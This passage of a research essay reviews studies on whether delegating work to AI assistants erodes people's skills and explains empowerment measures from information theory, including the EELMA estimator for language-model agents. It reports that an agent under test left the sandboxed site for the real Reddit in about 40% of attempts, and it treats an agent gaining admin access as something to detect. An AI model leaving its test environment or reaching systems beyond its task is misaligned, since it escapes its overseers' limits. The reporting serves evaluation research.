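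These groups are very small and the programmers chose their own styles, so the table is mainly a source of ideas to test. It suggests that how much code an assistant writes may matter less than what the person does next. The two highest scorers and the four who delegated everything all had the assistant write their code, but only the two highest scorers then asked about it.

The quiz also doesn't directly test which options people keep. It had no questions that required writing code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores. A programmer who fails a question about Trio might still get a program working with the documentation and an afternoon to work on it, so a test of that option would have to provide both.

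Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping people from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Secret use during the learning task hides a real difference between the two groups by making them more alike. Secret use during the final test is worse, because the test no longer measures what people can do alone.

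### How much people gain from practice alone

People usually get better at a task by doing it, whether or not they have help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured this improvement with logic puzzles in which people used five clues to put six objects in order. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then with or without access to AI for 20 minutes, and finally alone again. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI. The others could pay a small part of their winnings to learn where one object belonged, at a low price for 43 people and a higher one for 39.

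The 75 people who never asked for help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last, a gain of 90% from practice alone. All three groups improved, so a study that had no control group and compared people only with their earlier scores could have reported that using AI nearly doubled their skill.

The group without AI gained 1.95 objects per minute, the high-price group 1.66 and the low-price group 1.32. This order fits the idea that cheap help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was significant only in a one-sided test that accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. Under a conventional two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 20% of the time. The difference may have been hard to detect because 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did, and so worked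 without AI, as the control group did.

The groups differed more clearly in speed. In the final phase, all three were about equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had AI. The low-price group would seem to have lost nothing if the test had no time limit, but many of them would fail if they had only 100 seconds per puzzle.

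Wu and colleagues also checked whether people's scores in the middle phase predicted their scores in the last one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. A company that judged its users' abilities from the work they produced with its assistant would overestimate those abilities in the same way.

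To estimate how much each person had learned, Wu and colleagues built a Bayesian model, which starts with rough assumptions about unknown quantities and updates them using the data. It treats ability as something nobody can observe directly, but which makes people both more accurate and faster:

accuracy = average accuracy + ability + noise

log of time taken = average log time − ability + noise

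final ability = initial ability + change

change = α₀ + α₁ × initial ability + α₂ × solo share + noise

Solo share is the fraction of a person's time on a puzzle that passed before they asked for help. Using accuracy and time together is sensible because either alone can mislead. For example, someone may be accurate only because they are slow.

The estimate for α₁ was −0.53, so people who started out weaker improved more. The estimate for α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% chance under the model of lying between 0.002 and 0.246. An extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, they found no association with learning. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for a minute and then asks for three hints may therefore learn more than someone who asks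 for one hint immediately. As in the other two studies, people chose how to behave, so more determined people may simply have worked alone longer and learned more.

The model also estimates how much each participant's ability changed, but with very wide margins of error. A few puzzles before and after are enough to draw some conclusions about a group, but far too few to measure how much a particular person has gained or lost.

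### Changing what the assistant made

Whether the charity manager can change her budget depends on the spreadsheet as well as on her. A researcher can test this by asking her and a stranger with similar skills to make the same change to the same spreadsheet. If both fail, the problem is probably the spreadsheet. If only the manager fails, she may need training more than a better spreadsheet. If only the stranger fails, the spreadsheet may work for the manager but be hard to hand over to a colleague.

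Most of the evidence on this comes from software, where people still do much of the upkeep even when an AI agent wrote the original code. In the projects that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined, people made almost nine in ten of the later sets of changes to agent-written code.

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested whether people could repair their own programs. Each of 78 novices had 90 minutes to build a web application that lets students enrol in courses. One group worked by hand and another had unrestricted AI. A third had AI but could not insert its code until a second AI model had accepted their explanation of how the code worked. The experimenter then switched off the AI and planted the same kind of bug in every program, so that courses vanished when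 the user refreshed the page. Within half an hour, 18 of the 26 people who had worked by hand fixed the bug, as did 16 of the 26 who had to explain the code, but only 6 of the 26 with unrestricted AI.

The comparison with the people who worked by hand is not quite fair, because their programs did less and a bug may be easier to find in a smaller program. Their programs passed 65% of the checks on average, compared with 92% for the unrestricted group's. The difference between the two AI groups is more convincing, because their programs were of similar quality, but it is imprecise with so few people. A rough 95% interval runs from 14 to 63 percentage points. Sankaranarayanan adds that the interruption itself may have helped, apart from the explaining. The result is still encouraging for an assistant's developer, since the people who had to explain the code kept most of the benefit of AI and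 could usually repair what they had made.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used a crossover design, in which each person works under every condition. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java by hand, wrote another with a language model, and only read the description of a third piece. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them without help.

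| Code | Errors found | Seconds per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 60 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 |

People who had used AI found fewer errors than authors but more than strangers, losing about two-fifths of the authors' advantage. But using AI had saved them ten minutes of programming on average, and searching the code afterwards took them only 30 seconds longer. That is a good trade-off for such a small program, though several participants expected the difference in understanding to be greater for larger programs.

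Before the search, 18 of the 33 people who rated their understanding gave both of their pieces of code the same rating. Higher ratings went with faster searches, so people's impressions were somewhat informative, but many did not notice a difference between code they had written and code they had generated. Asking people to predict their performance on each task might reveal more than asking how well they understand the code as a whole.

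A larger experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), tested developers on code that other people had written. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new developers to extend one of those solutions without AI. The 151 participants were nearly all professionals. The new developers took a median of 136 minutes if the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. The difference was not significant, and the 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

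The experiment found no sign that code written with AI was harder for strangers to change, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest penalty. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole programs became common. Together with the results from Oertel and colleagues, it suggests that a person who delegates may get a good product and still lose the familiarity that comes from having made it. Spreadsheets could be different, because many charity managers have never needed the kind of strong conventions that programmers have for making code readable to others.

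### Evidence from hospitals and schools

Laboratory tasks last minutes or hours, while people may use an assistant at work for years. The best-known study of deskilling at work, by Budzyń and colleagues, concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and 648 after. With that many procedures, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance if the procedures were independent of one another.

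The study did not assign AI use at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of using AI from other changes over time. For example, doctors may have started using AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the rest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding contested and notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of AI. The study is a good reason to run a trial in clinics, but not a reliable measure of how much skill doctors lose.

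The same review describes a longer record from aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If delegating office work has a similar effect, testing only whether the manager can type a new formula would miss the main loss. The test should also require her to work out why a total is wrong without being told where to look.

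*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports on students using an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students did worse in supervised tests on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, but seemed to do better in unsupervised work. Some of the test questions were a randomly assigned sample of earlier material, so the platform's tailoring of questions to each student cannot explain the drop. Students' use of AI during practice is still an inference, and other things changed in schools over the same years.

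Randomised trials in education give mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys several of them. In one with 839 Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse in an exam without it than students who had never had AI. A version that withheld direct answers largely avoided the harm. In a programming trial with 275 people, neither of two AI tools made any real difference to an unassisted test. The survey also reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), while restricted access had a smaller effect that was not significant. Restricting an assistant's help is therefore not always necessary for learning.

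Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found that some of the benefit of using AI carried over to an exercise immediately afterwards without it, particularly for less educated participants, and found no evidence of harm. The researchers avoid calling this learning, because the exercise did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task. That distinction may not matter much when estimating options. If people can do something on their own that they could not have done otherwise, they have gained an option, though a later test would be needed to show whether they keep it.

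These trials differ in the tasks people did, how the assistant behaved and what was tested, so averaging their results into one figure for "the effect of AI" would not help the charity manager. A developer who wants to know how delegating budgets affects people needs to test people who delegate them.

### How many people to test

The number of people required depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose researchers will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two groups of equal size, the approximate formula is

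people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.2, as in the second fraction experiment, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or about 390 people per group.

| Difference (d) | People per group | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 29 | Shen and Tamkin's quiz |
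| 0.45 | 78 | First fraction experiment |
| 0.20 | 392 | Second fraction experiment |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | Half the effect in the second fraction experiment |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Shen and Tamkin chose their sample size after a pilot with 20 people suggested an effect of 1.7. They sensibly halved this to 0.85, for which 26 people per group is enough. But if the true effect were 0.2, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in nine. Any significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because with 26 people per group a difference has to be at least around 0.55 to count as significant.

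A single pass-or-fail task needs even more people than an average over several tasks, because one attempt gives less information about a person. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 77% to 71% on such a task would take about 830 people per group. Adjusting for pre-test scores reduces the number needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores in the final test, the number falls by about half, from 392 to 200.

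Dropouts further increase the number of people needed. If only a third of participants finished, as in the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, researchers would have to recruit almost 1,200 people per group to end up with 392. Dropouts can also bias the results, however many people are recruited. If the managers who struggle most with a delegated budget stop answering emails, the remaining managers will make the group look more capable than it was.

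Testing many goals also raises the risk of a false alarm. If delegation has no effect and eight independent goals each carry a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. It is better to choose one main result in advance, such as the expected number of goals, and to treat results for single goals as leads. A full study of the charity managers, with all three groups, would then need nearly 1,200 people to complete it, or about 600 with a good pre-test. A large company could do this for a common task, but nobody could do it for every task an assistant performs. The study would estimate the net change but give only upper and lower limits on the share of managers who lose an option.

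### Options that the test misses

Some options matter only in rare circumstances, such as when a funder withdraws. Waiting for this to happen is impractical, but researchers can simulate it by telling the manager that a grant has been withdrawn and asking for a new forecast by the end of the day. They can only simulate emergencies that someone has thought of, and a manager who knows she is in a study may be calmer than she would be if salaries were at stake.

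Slow changes are just as hard to measure. None of the three main experiments tested people more than about an hour after they started the experiment, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use. Finding out whether a manager can still build a budget after five years of delegating would take a five-year study. Over that time, people in the control group would probably start using AI for other work, and the assistant would change too. The experiments above used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, which answered questions in a sidebar. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that need fewer instructions, but they did not test any.

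Testing people without any help can also underestimate the options they have. Outside a study, the manager could ask the treasurer, search the web or pay a consultant. If the test is meant to show what she could do when one supplier closes, it should allow all of those, and perhaps a rival assistant as well. Without them, it would measure how much she knows instead.

An unassisted test also misses options that depend on the assistant. Someone who cannot read German may be able to apply for a grant from a German foundation if the assistant translates, but not without it. That gain would show up in the results of the group that keeps the assistant. Averaging the two groups' results would require knowing how often the assistant will be unavailable, which a two-hour test cannot measure.

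## Measuring influence over the future: empowerment

Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is the amount of influence a person's actions could have on what happens next, whatever the person wants. It is therefore not limited to a list of goals, as an unassisted test is. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out when they might need it.

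### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before anyone learns what it is. If an outcome S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. If one of the four has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because a guess that the likely outcome will occur is seldom wrong.

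Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If A is an action,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action. Suppose a spreadsheet has four buttons, each of which reliably opens a different report, and someone presses them equally often. Our uncertainty about the report is 2 bits before we know which button they pressed and zero afterwards, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four buttons opened the same report, it would be zero.

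Unreliable actions carry less information. Suppose a light switch gives the opposite of the intended result 10% of the time. If someone uses both positions equally often, the uncertainty about the light is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The mutual information falls to zero if the switch fails half the time, but goes back to 1 bit if it fails every time, because the position then determines whether the light is on.

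Mutual information also depends on how often the person takes each action. If nobody ever touches a perfect switch, it scores zero. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers use channel capacity to work out how fast a noisy telephone line or radio link can carry messages. In empowerment, the action is the message sent and the outcome is the message received.

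### The definition of empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the channel capacity between what an agent does and what it later senses. For an agent in state s,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where S′ is the later state, as far as the agent can perceive it. In the n-step version, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state after the last one.

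When every sequence of actions has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent that can move in four directions or stay put in a maze of 100 squares. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits at the worst starting position, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it can reach 46. In a predictable world, empowerment therefore ranks option sets exactly as counting the reachable states does, but the two measures differ when actions are unreliable or their possible results overlap.

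Empowerment counts only the changes an agent can detect. In another of Klyubin's simulations, an agent shares a room with a box it can push. If the agent can see the box, standing near it raises its empowerment, because pushing the box makes more results possible. If the agent can't see the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere.

Empowerment can also reflect the value of a tool. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated agent in a grid with a key that unlocks certain areas. An agent that sought states of high empowerment picked up the key and went to the middle of the grid, although nobody had told it that keys or open doors were good. The charity manager's editing licence has a similar effect, since it lets her make changes she otherwise couldn't.

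### Why the definition takes a maximum

Assuming that the agent acts at random would be easier but would miss important options, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same state and one leads somewhere else. If the agent chooses at random, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because an agent that took the unusual action half the time would have two equally likely results. Similarly, a menu with 99 links to the same help page and one button that unlocks the budget gives the manager a real choice between two outcomes, and only the capacity reflects that choice.

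Random behaviour also tends to end badly over longer periods. Jung and colleagues analyse a small environment with three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can't leave. From one of the other states, the agent can reach two distinct results over any number of steps, so its empowerment stays at 1 bit. If it acts at random, the effective number of results falls from 2 after one step to 1.45 after three and 1.14 after five, because most random sequences end in the trap. Similarly, typing at random into a spreadsheet would soon ruin it, so the results of random typing are a poor measure of what its owner could do with it.

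### How to estimate it

If there are few states and we know the probable results of each action, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute the capacity:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate the overall probability of each outcome, p(s′).
3. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) ln [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)].
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by exp(d(a)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
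5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mutual information stops rising.

In the example with 100 actions, the unusual one starts with a probability of 1%. Its score is ln 100, so step 4 multiplies its probability by 100, to 1, and raises the combined probability of the others from 0.99 to 1. Rescaling gives the unusual action 50%, which is already the best answer. Noise slows the process. If a switch always turns a light off but turns it on only half the time, the share of attempts to turn it on goes from 50% to 46%, then 44%, and settles at 40%, which gives a capacity of 0.32 bits.

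The main obstacle to measuring empowerment is the number of possible action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies this number by the number of available actions. Someone with 20 spreadsheet commands has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten steps.

If actions could set continuous quantities such as positions and temperatures exactly and without noise, the capacity would be infinite, because a number with unlimited decimal places can store unlimited information. Dividing the range into bins avoids this but creates arbitrary differences. Salge and colleagues give the example of rounding to whole numbers, which makes 0.6 and 1.4 the same state but 1.4 and 1.6 different ones. An agent that moves 0.2 at a time then seems to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0.

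Jung and colleagues instead estimate empowerment by sampling. For each action sequence, they draw possible outcomes from a model of the environment, then calculate how likely each outcome would have been under every other sequence. An outcome that many sequences could easily have produced adds little to the estimate. The method works with many kinds of noise, but the computation in each round of the algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues also show how to learn the model from observed steps, and they predict several steps ahead by feeding each average prediction into the next. This ignores the uncertainty that builds up with each step. The omission hardly matters over three or five steps, but it could make a long chain of actions look more dependable than it is.

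A faster approach assumes that the outcome is roughly proportional to the actions, plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise:

outcome = G × actions + noise

The matrix G describes how strongly each action affects each part of the outcome. Standard algebra splits this relationship into separate channels, each of which contributes

½ log₂(1 + signal / noise)

A channel whose signal is 3 times as strong as its noise contributes 1 bit, and one whose signal is 15 times as strong contributes 2. The total strength of the actions needs a limit, or the capacity would again be infinite. A procedure called water-filling divides that total among the channels, favouring the clearest ones. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, combined Gaussian assumptions with neural networks to avoid repeated sampling. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised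 Stabilization*, learned G from recorded actions and outcomes, including camera images.

These methods suit pendulums and robots, where pushing slightly harder usually moves something slightly further. They are less suited to spreadsheets, where changing one character in a formula might alter a total by a penny or fill the page with error messages.

Variational methods make fewer assumptions about the environment. They train a model, q, to guess the action from its result, and use the inequality

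I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ p(a | s)]

If someone presses four buttons equally often and the model always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the right-hand side is 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 bits. This is a lower bound, so a model that predicts poorly will underestimate the influence of the actions. To estimate empowerment, researchers also have to search for the pattern of actions that maximizes the bound. Zhao and colleagues found that methods of this kind were often biased and unstable in training, and often needed a lot of data.

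Contrastive estimators learn by picking an action's real outcome from among decoys taken from other episodes. The more an action helps to identify its outcome, the more information it carries. The standard version's estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits with K candidates, so the limit for 256 candidates is 8 bits. These estimators work well on text and images, but they usually learn from recorded behaviour, which may be far from the pattern of actions that would reach channel capacity.

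### Effective empowerment

Some researchers therefore measure empowerment without maximising over the strategies a person could use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states while the person and an assistant behave as they actually do. They pick the later state at random, favouring the near future, and average over the situations the person gets into. The measure can then be estimated from recordings of current behaviour, without finding out what the person could do under a better strategy. They developed it as a goal for training assistants.

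Ji and colleagues call the original measure potential empowerment and compare it with effective empowerment using the example of a hiker on a mountain. A hiker at the top has high potential empowerment because they could take any of several trails down. Hikers who actually take different trails have high effective empowerment. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is the maximum over all possible patterns of behaviour, including the person's actual one.

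The difference between potential and effective empowerment comes from unchosen options. Suppose the charity manager can reliably edit her budget but needs to in only one month out of twelve. If we consider only whether she edits it in a given month, her potential empowerment is 1 bit and her effective empowerment is 0.41 bits. If her funders become less dependable and she has to edit it twice as often, her effective empowerment rises to 0.65 bits, although her ability hasn't changed. If she stops editing, it falls to zero, whether she has lost the ability or has nothing to change. Effective empowerment would likewise be zero for both Sen's fasting person and his starving person if neither ever ate.

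Consistent behaviour also lowers effective empowerment, so a person's score can fall when they become more decisive. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that someone with a fixed goal who always responds to a given situation in the same way generates no information through their actions, however successful they are, while someone who tries things at random may generate a lot.

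### EELMA: measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a contrastive estimator of effective empowerment for agents that read and write text. EELMA uses records of what an agent observed, what it did next and what it observed later. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. EELMA then learns two scores for recognising the later observation, one based on the current observation alone and one that also uses the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action mattered.

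Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. In these games they could also estimate effective empowerment directly, by counting how often each action led to each state. EELMA's estimates correlated with the direct ones, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers described the same grid positions in different words, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits because it treated every new phrase as a new state, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

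The next test compared four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, which depended on both success and speed (rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94). On shopping sites there was hardly any relationship, possibly because the difficult part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited.

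The failures are more relevant to measuring people's options. On the Reddit-like site, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored well for empowerment but badly on the tasks. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the test site for outside pages, including the real Reddit. In a simulated retail service, smaller models scored higher for empowerment than a larger one because they made varied invalid requests and received varied error messages. All of them completed only 3–7% of the tasks. In both cases, the actions had clear but useless effects.

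EELMA did pick out at least one important kind of action. When an agent had to find login details for a shopping site's administration panel, entering valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is an estimation error, and the gap is more informative than either number. A sudden rise like this could help a developer notice that an agent has gained access to something it shouldn't have.

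Running EELMA takes little compute once the records exist. Training it took about four hours on one high-end graphics processor, and for WebArena it added about 5% to the cost of collecting the records. But Song and colleagues could run an agent hundreds of times, whereas the manager makes one budget a year. They also measured only the agents' influence, not that of anyone the agents worked for. An assistant that took over more of a budget would have more influence over it, while its user might have less.

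### A user's empowerment before and after delegation

A small version of the calculation is possible with the invented figures for the charity manager. Suppose she can leave the budget model as it is, change an assumption, add an income source or fix an error, and that a failed attempt leaves the file unchanged. Leaving it alone always works. If she succeeds at each of the other three with some probability r when she tries, the capacity for the probabilities used here is

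E = log₂(1 + Σ 2^(−h(r)/r))

where h(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r, and the sum covers the three attempts.

| Situation | Change an assumption | Add an income source | Fix an error | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built it herself | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.69 bits |
| Delegated, assistant gone | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.97 bits |
| Delegated, assistant still available | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.89 bits |

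If everything worked every time, she would have 2 bits of empowerment. After delegating the task and losing the assistant, she has about as much influence as someone with two perfectly reliable choices. If she had built the model herself, she would have the equivalent of 3.2 such choices.

These results seem sensible, but they depend on what counts as an action. In the table, an action is an attempt, such as trying to fix an error, so the manager's skill affects her chance of success. An action could also be a keystroke, a menu command or a message to the assistant. Researchers would have to choose one definition and use it in every situation they compare. If they counted messages to the assistant only after delegation, the manager's empowerment would increase just because the list of actions was longer.

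Researchers also have to choose which parts of the later state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent is trying to control. Without one, trivial parts of a spreadsheet can dominate the result. A single notes cell that accepts any whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 adds almost 20 bits, far more than all the figures in the table combined. The selection should probably include the forecast, the formulas and the totals, but choosing them requires someone to decide what matters, which is much of the work of drawing up a list of goals.

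The sensor can also represent what either the manager or an accountant would notice. If the manager can't tell a repaired formula from one that is still wrong, a sensor based on her view of the spreadsheet doesn't count repairing it toward her empowerment, but one based on an accountant's view would.

The horizon can be too short or too long. In the maze, an agent that looks only one step ahead can't tell a tiny room from an open field unless a wall is right next to it. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every square from anywhere, so all positions seem equally good. Similarly, the manager's empowerment over the next minute would be a poor guide to whether she could prepare for a trustees' meeting. Given a year and a spreadsheet course, she could probably do everything in the table whether or not she had delegated the budget. One working day is a reasonable compromise.

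Over a whole day, she would also look at the results of her first changes before deciding what to try next. Most calculations of empowerment leave this out by fixing the whole sequence of actions in advance, which is a poor fit for repairing a spreadsheet. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far, which can raise the capacity but never lower it, and makes the calculation harder. Salge and colleagues expected this change to make little difference in most of the settings they had in mind, but finding an error in somebody else's formulas seems likely to be an exception.

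All of these calculations require a model of each action's effects. The model could use the manager's own expectations, but the result would then measure how much influence she thinks she has. Predictions from the assistant that built the budget would reflect its mistakes about what she understands. Success rates from unassisted tests would be more trustworthy, but collecting them requires the kind of study that calculating empowerment might have avoided.

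### What logs leave out

Logs from the assistant or the spreadsheet program record only what people did and what happened next. If no manager in the logs ever tried to remove a grant, the logs cannot be used to estimate a manager's chance of succeeding. Records from other users can help only if those users have similar skills and files.

Even for actions that people did take, a log can be misleading about cause and effect. Managers who open the formula editor may usually end up with correct budgets only because they were already better with spreadsheets. Salge and colleagues specify that calculating empowerment requires the probability of an outcome when someone intervenes to choose the action, not just how often the action and outcome occur together.

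Researchers can estimate effective empowerment from logged behaviour alone. But a manager who delegates will probably edit her spreadsheet less often, so her score will fall even if she could still edit it.

### Influence over things that don't matter

Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike, so it needs no list of goals. It therefore faces the main objection to counting options, which is that trivial options count as much as important ones. A choice among six colour schemes that all work perfectly counts as 2.58 bits, while a choice about whether a withdrawn grant stays in the forecast counts as only 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an extreme example in which a board of meaningless switches gives a person high empowerment but puts all their goals out of reach.

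Failed attempts can also count as influence. In the table, a failed attempt leaves the manager's file unchanged. Suppose instead that each kind of failed attempt damages the file in a different, recognisable way, such as missing totals after a failed repair and duplicated rows after a failed attempt to add income. Anyone looking at the file could then tell what she had tried to do. Her empowerment would be the full 2 bits in every situation in the table, even where she has only a 20% chance of fixing an error.

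Empowerment does help with goals under some conditions. Ji and colleagues prove that when states are separate and equally likely to turn out to be valuable, higher potential empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well an agent can adapt to a new goal. Myers and colleagues prove a similar result for effective empowerment over long horizons, assuming that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. But a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't determine which of two states is better, and Ji and colleagues give an example in which the state with less empowerment is better for adapting. They also show that if some states matter more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while providing almost no ability to adapt. A charity manager cares about only a few features of her budget, so the assumption of evenly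 spread goals describes her situation poorly.

### Knowing which action to take

The maximum in the definition also assumes that the person can use every action to its best effect. The owner of a safe with a six-digit code can open it or leave it shut, so the owner's empowerment is 1 bit. A stranger can press the same keys, and one of the million possible codes would open the safe, so the stranger's empowerment, calculated over key presses, is also 1 bit. The calculation is the same as for the menu with one useful button among a hundred. Taking the maximum gives the right value for the owner but greatly overstates the stranger's empowerment, because the stranger doesn't know the code.

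The same thing happens if a researcher describes the manager's actions as keystrokes. She is physically able to type some sequence of keys that would repair her budget. Her empowerment would therefore be the same whether she had built the spreadsheet herself or had never seen it before, and the score would not reflect any understanding she lost by delegating the task. Effective empowerment excludes sequences she would never think of, but it also excludes those she knows well and has had no reason to use.

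Defining actions as attempts, as in the table, means the calculation again accounts for what she knows. But the researcher then needs a list of things she might attempt and her chance of succeeding at each. Converting those figures into bits adds little that would help her prepare for the March meeting.

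## Measuring how many goals a person could attain

An assistant could give someone a lot of empowerment, meaning possible influence over what happens next, and still leave them unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an imaginary environment. A person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, and entering each one is a possible goal. The environment also has a board of seven switches unrelated to these goals. An assistant makes either the room doors or the switches work, but not both.

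If the switches work, then at each step the person can flip one of the seven or wait. Over three steps, these eight choices allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore keep the doors shut. With more switches or more steps, the gap in empowerment grows without limit.

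Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by scoring the goals directly. Their measure, individual power, is 2 bits when the doors work, because the person can reach any of four goals. It falls to minus infinity when the person can't reach any goal.

### The chance of attaining one goal

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an earlier proposal, scored a situation by how well an artificial agent could still carry out other tasks in it, treating every possible goal state as equally likely. Heitzig and Potham apply a similar idea to people. They ask how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list if the person pursued it. They do not try to learn which goal the person has, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

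A goal, in this approach, is a set of situations in which the person would have what they wanted. The attainment probability of goal g in situation s, written C(s, g), follows three rules:

- If the goal already holds in s, C(s, g) = 1.
- If s is an endpoint and the goal doesn't hold, C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the situations s′ that could come next.

The average depends on how the person would pursue g and on how everyone else, including the assistant, behaves. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach.

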